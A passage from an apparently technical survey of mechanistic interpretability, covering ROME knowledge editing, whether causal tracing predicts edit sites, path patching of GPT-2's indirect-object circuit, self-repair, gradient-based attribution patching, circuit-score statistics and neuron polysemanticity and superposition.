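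$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary across ordinary text, which lets the update change other associations as little as possible. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

On 7,500 CounterFact records, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the new, false object a higher probability than the true one on almost all the prompts used for editing and on 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For related subjects that the edit was not meant to affect, it gave the true object the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different tokens and layers, edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the region that tracing had identified. The researchers took this agreement as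 confirmation that the MLP layers store the facts.

The edits were narrower than a person's change of belief would be. Changing how a model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods guided by causal tracing generally do poorly at preserving similar but unrelated knowledge.

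### Does tracing predict where editing works?

Meng and colleagues found that layers with high average tracing effects were also, on average, good layers for editing. Hase and colleagues asked whether this relationship holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing finds the fact about the Space Needle's location in layer 18 and the one about the Eiffel Tower's in layer 5, each fact should be easiest to edit at the layer where tracing found it.

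*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, restoring five MLP layers at a time. It then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. The rewrite score measures how much an edit raises the probability of the new object, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

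A regression across all the layers gave the same result. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited in GPT-J, yet edits within that range changed them successfully.

ROME's rewrite score averaged above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Scores therefore varied too little within a layer for tracing to predict much, and much of the variance explained by layer probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. But tracing added just 2.4 percentage points for paraphrases, even though layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance there. Results were similar with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting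 activations to zero.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the facts were spread over so many layers that any edit hit part of them. They selected the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and for these facts tracing added 0.2 points. They also tried other editing tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one that the model already had. The relationship was closest when they trained a model to give the right answer even when the subject was noisy. In that task, tracing added about 3 points with ordinary fine-tuning methods, but the task closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

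Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can override information from other layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. They summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that the middle layers were interchangeable, and cited a study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues (2021) to show that exchanging layers changes a transformer's behaviour little. Hase and colleagues cite the same study to show that arbitrary exchanges do great damage, and they therefore regard their own explanation as surprising and in need of testing.

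Benz, Stöpler and colleagues' *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (2026) includes a case that fits the idea that an edit overrides a stored fact rather than replacing it. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token scores after each layer, as if the model stopped there. For "Elon Musk was born in", a token associated with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. A single case cannot establish a general pattern, but it shows how an edit can change an answer without reproducing the process that led to the original one.

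Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped reveal the importance of MLP activations at the last subject token, and editing there does work better on average than editing at other tokens. In their view, tracing measures where a model carries factual information while processing a prompt, which need not be the best place to intervene. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers modest support for tracing as a practical guide. In Gemma 3, editing the layers chosen by tracing instead of the last three raised a fine-grained generalisation score from 70.9 to 75.0. Success on the edited facts barely changed, but preservation of closely related facts fell from 19.8 to 17.4. The last three layers are a weak alternative, so beating them is little evidence that tracing finds the best layers.

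### Rewording, training and window size

If a fact has one location, tracing should find it however the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues tried several wordings in GPT-2 XL:

| Fact | Wording | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, Paris | "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| Eiffel Tower, Paris | "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| Eiffel Tower, Paris | "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
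| Space Needle, Seattle | "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
| Space Needle, Seattle | "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |

They call these cases exploratory and say the variation needs systematic study. The traced layers still fall in the middle of the network, which is consistent with facts being stored across a broad region but not with choosing one layer to edit.

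The width of the restored window can also move the peak. Hase and colleagues point out that a ten-layer window centred near layer 1 covers only five layers, because the rest of the window falls below the first layer, whereas one centred near layer 5 covers all ten. Facts that peak at layer 5 with a wide window may therefore peak closer to layer 1 with a narrow one.

Further training can also shift the layer where a trace peaks. *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose six neighbouring layers for editing, compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The traces kept their general shape, but in Qwen3 the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14.

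### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP layer with several smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Tracing the whole layer cannot show whether one expert or a group is responsible for recalling a fact. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced individual experts in two such models and measured the effect as a change in logit difference. They used 128 facts per model to choose layers and experts, then tested those choices on another 128.

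In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring only expert 69 in that layer raised it by 0.46, about half as much. Inserting the expert's contribution from a different fact lowered the difference slightly, so the expert's effect depended on the fact. Restoring expert 69 alone never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

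The result was different for Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts per token. The selected expert restored less than the other active expert in its layer, but the pair chosen by the router restored more than randomly sampled pairs. The effect could therefore be attributed to the pair but not to one expert alone. All these interventions were at the last token of the prompt, where the model assembles its answer, and Lu and colleagues state that they do not identify where the knowledge is stored.

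Masked diffusion models provide another test because they fill in blank positions over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of working from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary language models of similar size. In all four, tracing found effects in the early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The site therefore does not depend on a model processing the subject before it has access to the relation.

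The peaks were weaker and more spread out in diffusion models than in ordinary models, even for facts to which both gave similar probabilities. Editing worked best in a range of layers that only partly overlapped with the traced layers, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits directly. Edits to one-token answers succeeded, but edits to longer answers failed much more often in diffusion models than in ordinary ones. The edits had been optimised with the answer entirely blank, but a diffusion model generates a long answer through partly filled versions. Including these versions in the optimisation restored much of the performance, which suggests that the failures were not caused by editing in the wrong place.

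### Tracing several components together

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replaced the activations of pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The joint effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The components with the largest individual effects may therefore not be the most effective set.

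Testing every possible set of components is impossible in practice, so one method replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to patch each component with a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the component keeps its own activation, at 1 it takes the replacement, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once to increase the effect, while a penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1 and keeps the set small.

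On a gender-bias test in GPT-2 medium, the gradient search selected 10 per cent of the attention heads and reached an effect of 0.203. Selecting the heads with the largest individual effects gave 0.191. Adding heads one at a time, choosing the best addition at each step, gave 0.208 but took almost six hours in the full experiment, compared with under two minutes for the gradient search. On CounterFact in a small version of GPT-2, the gradient search also found more influential sets of neurons than ranking neurons individually did.

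The choice of units affected which components the search selected. When Yan and colleagues searched heads and neurons together, the search selected almost only neurons. GPT-2 medium has far more neurons (24,576) than heads (384), and the neurons' combined effect was also much stronger. When each layer's neurons were grouped into one unit, the search selected both heads and MLP layers.

### Patching weights instead of activations

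A head that gathers information from many earlier neurons can have a large effect even if the decisive associations are in those neurons' weights. *Weight Patching* addresses this by keeping the prompt the same and transferring weights between two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. If the base model behaves more like the trained version after receiving one component's weights from it, those weights contain part of what training added.

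The measure is internal. Sun, Zhang and colleagues first find the direction in which an instruction shifts the trained model's residual stream at a chosen layer and token. They then calculate how closely the stream in each model aligns with this direction. The score for a component $c$ is the fraction of the gap that its weights close:

$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with trained } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

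Here $F$ is the alignment, and the published score is the average of this fraction over prompts. For comparison, they copied the component's activation from the trained model into the base model without changing its weights.

When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to answer in capital letters, copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in much earlier layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered considerably more. Sun, Zhang and colleagues infer that the capability originates in the early neurons and that the heads collect and route their signals.

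They tested this connection by tracing backwards from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply them. For the capital-letters task, an average of 51 per cent of these neurons were also found by patching weights. Across six formatting tasks in the same model, the average was 35 per cent. The overlap supports the proposed division of labour, though patching weights did not find most of the neurons traced from a typical head.

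Patching the weights of every neuron took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient-based estimate took seconds, but for the larger model only 49 per cent of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons matched the exact results. The estimate is therefore useful for finding candidate neurons, which then need testing by patching.

These experiments concern instructions such as avoiding commas or adding a title, so they do not show that GPT-2 XL stores facts in early neurons. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) applies a similar intervention to facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. It switches between the original and fine-tuned weights by component and token position, for example using the fine-tuned MLP weights in the upper half of the network only at the last token. If the model then recalls the new fact, the fine-tuned weights at that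 position are sufficient for recall. Both methods need a second model that lacks the capability or fact. Such a model is hard to obtain for a fact learned in the original training, such as the location of the Space Needle.

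## From single components to circuits

Activation patching can show that an attention head affects a model's answer, but not which later components the head works through. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed a more selective method, path patching. They used it to map how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task, for example completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. While testing it, they found that the model could lose some of its most important heads and still answer correctly, which makes any ablation harder to interpret.

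### Path patching

Path patching measures how one head, the sender, affects a later part of the model, the receiver, excluding effects that pass through other heads. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. A head compares the query from the current token with the key from each earlier token to determine where to attend, and it copies values from the tokens it attends to.

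Wang and colleagues paired each prompt with a second one containing three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its activation from the second prompt and holding every other head at its original activation.
3. Record the input that reaches the receiver in this run.
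4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, so the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers, which are recomputed. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the output.

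### The indirect-object circuit

On this task, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with the final residual stream as the receiver. Three heads, the name movers, clearly raised the logit difference, and two others clearly lowered it. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each one would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

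The queries of these three heads then became the next receiver, which led to the four earlier heads that control where the name movers attend, and the search continued from there. It produced seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal its position |
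| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" (S is the subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last token and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Supply the answer when the name movers are missing |

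Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that altered one or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$LD \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more than the name. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" by 3.16 logits.

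If GPT-2 small relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time. With a control sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent.

The circuit leaves the MLP layers largely unexplained. Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well when they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

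### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside it. They replaced each head's activation with its average over prompts that had the same sentence template but three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary task prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

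Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ remains intact, and $F(M)$ that of the full model $M$. A circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the 26-head circuit the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

Faithfulness cannot reveal missing alternatives. If a model contains two circuits that work like the inputs of an OR gate, either one alone is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

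$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the heads in $K$ are ablated too. If $K$ is the whole of the first circuit, nothing remains of $C$, but the model still answers correctly using the second one, and the gap is large.

There are too many possible sets to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap found one of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The sets that the search found combined heads from several classes in ways that Wang and colleagues could not interpret.

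A third criterion, minimality, requires that for each head $v$ there is some set $K$ such that removing $v$ from $C \setminus K$ has a large effect, measured by $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$. Every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1 per cent of the model's logit difference.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It omitted the backup and negative name movers and some weaker heads, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, because its performance suffered much more than the model's.

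### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads now wrote the answer to the output, and that the negative name movers opposed it less. This is self-repair, in which later components offset the loss of an earlier one.

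Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, caused self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

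Self-repair becomes visible when one compares two measures of a head's importance. The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the right token's logit, calculated from its output with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the head is ablated and later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

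$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablation removes all of this, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. To find where the 0.3 comes from, researchers compare the direct effect of every later component before and after the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated middle layers, later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from later attention layers, which increased their contribution. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top choice but lowered it less after the ablation.

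Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads too, on ordinary text and in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. One of the two mechanisms they identified is the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the stream is divided by a smaller number and the other components' contributions end up larger. By a rough estimate, this offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

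The second mechanism, anti-erasure, involves neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds to it by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but which ones depended on the prompt.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In their view, the compensating units already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation releases that opposition rather than switching anything on.

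They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. In each, they identified one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations gradually from the value on the original statement ($\lambda = 1$) to the value on a matched statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). If a later unit $r$ merely stands by as a replacement, its contribution should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone. If it opposes the signal all along, its contribution should change steadily:

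$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at the midpoint, and a negative $\gamma_r$ means the unit counteracts the signal. Of the 81 later units that the neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between.

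Zero, mean and resample ablation each correspond to some value of $\lambda$, but the value differs from prompt to prompt and the experimenter does not choose it, so part of the variation in self-repair may come from the ablations themselves. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes. This supports their account for most of those heads but leaves three unexplained. The four larger models were tested on only one task, with units chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth.

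Whatever its cause, self-repair makes a small drop after ablation weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches mostly still work, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. Components near the threshold for inclusion may still be wrongly included or excluded.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Patching every unit separately requires at least one run of the model per unit and prompt. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, and even more connections between them. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all these effects from a single backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how sensitive the output is to each number in the network.

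Let $M(a)$ be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let patching change $a$ to $a + \delta$. A Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

where $\nabla M(a)$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One run on each prompt supplies $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every gradient.

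The estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the activation, but it fails when the output levels off. Suppose $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$, which flattens out as it approaches 1. Patching $a$ from 0 to 4 raises the output by 0.98, but the slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 4, about four times too large. Patching from 4 to 0 lowers the output by 0.98, but the slope at 4 is only 0.018, so the predicted fall is 0.07 and the component looks almost irrelevant. Attention weights can level off in a similar way, since none can exceed 1.

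Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the way:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\, dt$$

This is exact, but in practice researchers average over a few points. In the example, five evenly spaced points between 0 and 4 give an estimate of 0.96. Doing this separately for every component again requires many passes. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that ten steps for each head would take about 25 GPU-days per task for an 8-billion-parameter model.

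Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids most of this cost by changing the whole input at once. It moves the token embeddings from one prompt to the other in $S$ steps and scores the connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{e + \frac{k}{S}(e' - e)}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $e$ and $e'$ are the prompts' embeddings. Each backward pass serves all the connections. The drawback is that every component changes together along this path, so the score need not equal the effect of patching one connection, however many steps are used.

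Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single backward pass but replaces some of the slopes with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides an output among the inputs that produced it. For a nonlinear function $f$, the coefficient is $f(a)/a$. At $a = 4$ in the example, this is 0.98/4, or about 0.25, and multiplying by the change of −4 gives the correct fall of 0.98. The match is exact because the patch sets the activation to zero. If the activation starts at zero instead, the coefficient is the limit of this ratio, which equals the slope, so the estimate is no better than the one from the slope.

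Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which requires one more backward pass. This term depends on the curvature of the whole rest of the network, which they found to be 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched unit's own nonlinearity and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections that use only the unit's own curvature therefore miss most of the error.

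A second-order correction can also overshoot. In the example, starting from 0, the second term is −8, which turns the estimate of 4 into −4. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 0.86. The same pattern appeared in real models. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
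|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |

The ratio of the second term to the first also helps identify unreliable estimates. In GPT-2, one head of the indirect-object circuit ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The ratio flagged this head, and the correction raised it to 12th. Correcting only the flagged heads gave 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28 per cent of the computation. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off.

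Gradients predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared gradient estimates with ablations of single dictionary features. The estimates had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where the ablation had any effect.

Even when the scores for single units are accurate, they may not add up to the score of a circuit. AND and OR gates are one cause, and chains are another. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which $u$ determines $v$, and $v$ determines the output. Patching either one alone changes the output by the full amount, so adding the two scores counts the effect twice. Researchers can use single-unit estimates to choose candidates, but they need to patch the chosen units together to measure their joint effect.

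### Circuit scores as statistical estimates

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers test it, as Miller and colleagues found. To test the indirect-object circuit, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, ran GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts and restored clean activations in parts of the circuit. Restoring only the three name movers recovered 96.4 per cent of the behaviour on average, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent. Yet removing the same three name movers from the intact model had reduced the behaviour by just 5 per cent. One would expect these heads to be almost sufficient but almost unnecessary, because the model has backup heads that can take over for them.

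Asiaee proposes that researchers state what a score averages over:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here $Y$ is the score for one prompt $X$ and one intervention $I$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions. The claim depends on $\Pi$. Asiaee compared a small network that classifies handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two gave the same answer 98.4 per cent of the time when each retained unit had a 10 per cent chance of taking its value from another image, but only 55.9 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent.

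Since researchers test a finite number of prompts, estimates of $\theta$ also need a margin of error. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, but researchers often watch the results and stop once they look convincing. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check the results. After 2,000 samples, a simple version gave a margin of about 7 percentage points for the indirect-object circuits, far too wide to separate the 3-head circuit from the 13-head one. A version that adapts to the variation in the data gave a margin of about half a point, and needed only 840 samples to establish that the three name movers recover at least 95 per cent of the behaviour. A researcher who scans many candidates and reports the best one needs wider margins, because some will score well by chance.

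*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researchers had not corrected for the number of brain locations they tested. The paper describes similar failures in AI. In one, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised or partly trained copy of the network and checking whether the trained model's result stands out.

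Passing this test is weak evidence for a circuit, because several different circuits may explain a trained model's behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks by Méloux and colleagues, which found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Collecting more samples cannot resolve this, since it only makes the estimate of each circuit's score more precise. The paper recommends more varied interventions when a network contains several sufficient mechanisms. In the indirect-object task, researchers found the backup heads only by removing all three name movers together.

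## Polysemantic neurons and the case against raw units

Ablating an S-inhibition head in the indirect-object circuit removes two signals at once, the name "John" and the position where it first appears. Many researchers believe that single neurons also carry several signals, and this is the main argument for intervening on features instead.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.
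2. Patching or ablating a neuron overwrites its activation, which changes every variable that the activation encodes. A variable here is any property of the input that can take different values, such as the landmark in a prompt or the language of the sentence.
3. The change in the output therefore combines the effects of several variables, and the experiment cannot assign it to one of them.
4. Units that encode one variable each would avoid this problem, so they are better units for locating behaviour.

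Few researchers would deny that the larger raw units, attention heads and the residual stream, encode many variables. In GPT-2 XL, an attention head produces 64 numbers at each token, and the residual stream holds 1,600. The dispute is about neurons, which each produce a single number.

### A two-neuron example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two variables. Let $a$ be 1 if the text is in French and 0 if it is in English, and let $b$ be 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it is a statement. Neuron 1 has activation $a + b$ and neuron 2 has activation $a - b$.

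An experimenter copies activations from a French statement (the source) into the run on an English question (the target):

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | $a$ (French) | $b$ (question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target with neuron 1 patched | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target with neuron 2 patched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target with only $a$ swapped | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

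Neuron 1 encodes both variables, but patching it changes nothing because its activation is 1 in both runs. Patching neuron 2 flips both variables. To change the language alone, the experimenter has to set neuron 1 to 2 and neuron 2 to 0, and neither value occurs in either run.

The choice of prompts also determines which neuron looks important. Suppose a later layer adds $3a$ to the logit of a French word. With the prompts above, patching neuron 2 raises that logit by the full 3, and patching neuron 1 doesn't change it. If the source is instead a French question and the target an English statement, the activations are (2, 0) on the source and (0, 0) on the target. Patching neuron 1 then has the full effect, and patching neuron 2 has none.

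Closely matched prompts help only in part. If the source is a French statement and the target is an English statement, the prompts differ only in language, and patching both neurons together changes only the language. But patching neuron 1 alone gives the activations (1, 0), which correspond to $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$. The model then behaves as if the text were half French and half a question, though neither prompt contains a question.

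A simple calculation recovers both variables exactly:

$$a = \frac{n_1 + n_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

The information is therefore cleanly separated in this layer, but along directions that do not line up with single neurons.

Mixing variables in this way is sometimes useful for a network's computation. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a layer that has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Since $xy = (x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$, the natural solution uses some neurons that respond to $x + y$ and others that respond to $x - y$. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ separately would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic. One could equally say that the network's variables are the sum and the difference, and that the researcher tested for the wrong ones.

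### Superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and one explanation for it is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. The two-neuron example has as many neurons as variables, so it involves no superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the phenomenon in very small networks. Each network compressed a list of $n$ features, $x$, into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h$, and then tried to rebuild the original:

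$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ represents one feature as a direction. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of learned constants. Training minimized the error in reconstructing the features, with more weight on the important ones.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When all five were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and discarded the rest. When each feature was zero 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

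The geometry of the pentagon shows why rare features can share space. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of the angle), while the other pairs overlap by −0.81. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the network computes 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a small negative constant added before the ReLU does the same to the 0.31s.

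The scheme fails when certain features are active together. If two features that aren't neighbours both have strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network would identify the wrong one. But if each feature is active 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, any pair is active together on only 1 per cent of inputs, and the network gains more from storing the extra features than it loses from those errors.

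The overlaps can be much smaller in higher dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. A layer with thousands of dimensions could in principle hold far more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once.

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. The features are also harder to separate than in the two-neuron example, because no linear calculation can recover five independent variables from two numbers. Recovering them requires assuming that most are zero, as sparse autoencoders do. Even an intervention along the right direction affects other features. In the pentagon, raising one feature by 1 shifts the reading of each neighbour by 0.31 before the ReLU.

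### Early evidence that neurons are polysemantic

The best-known examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined in *Zoom In* (2020). One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it.

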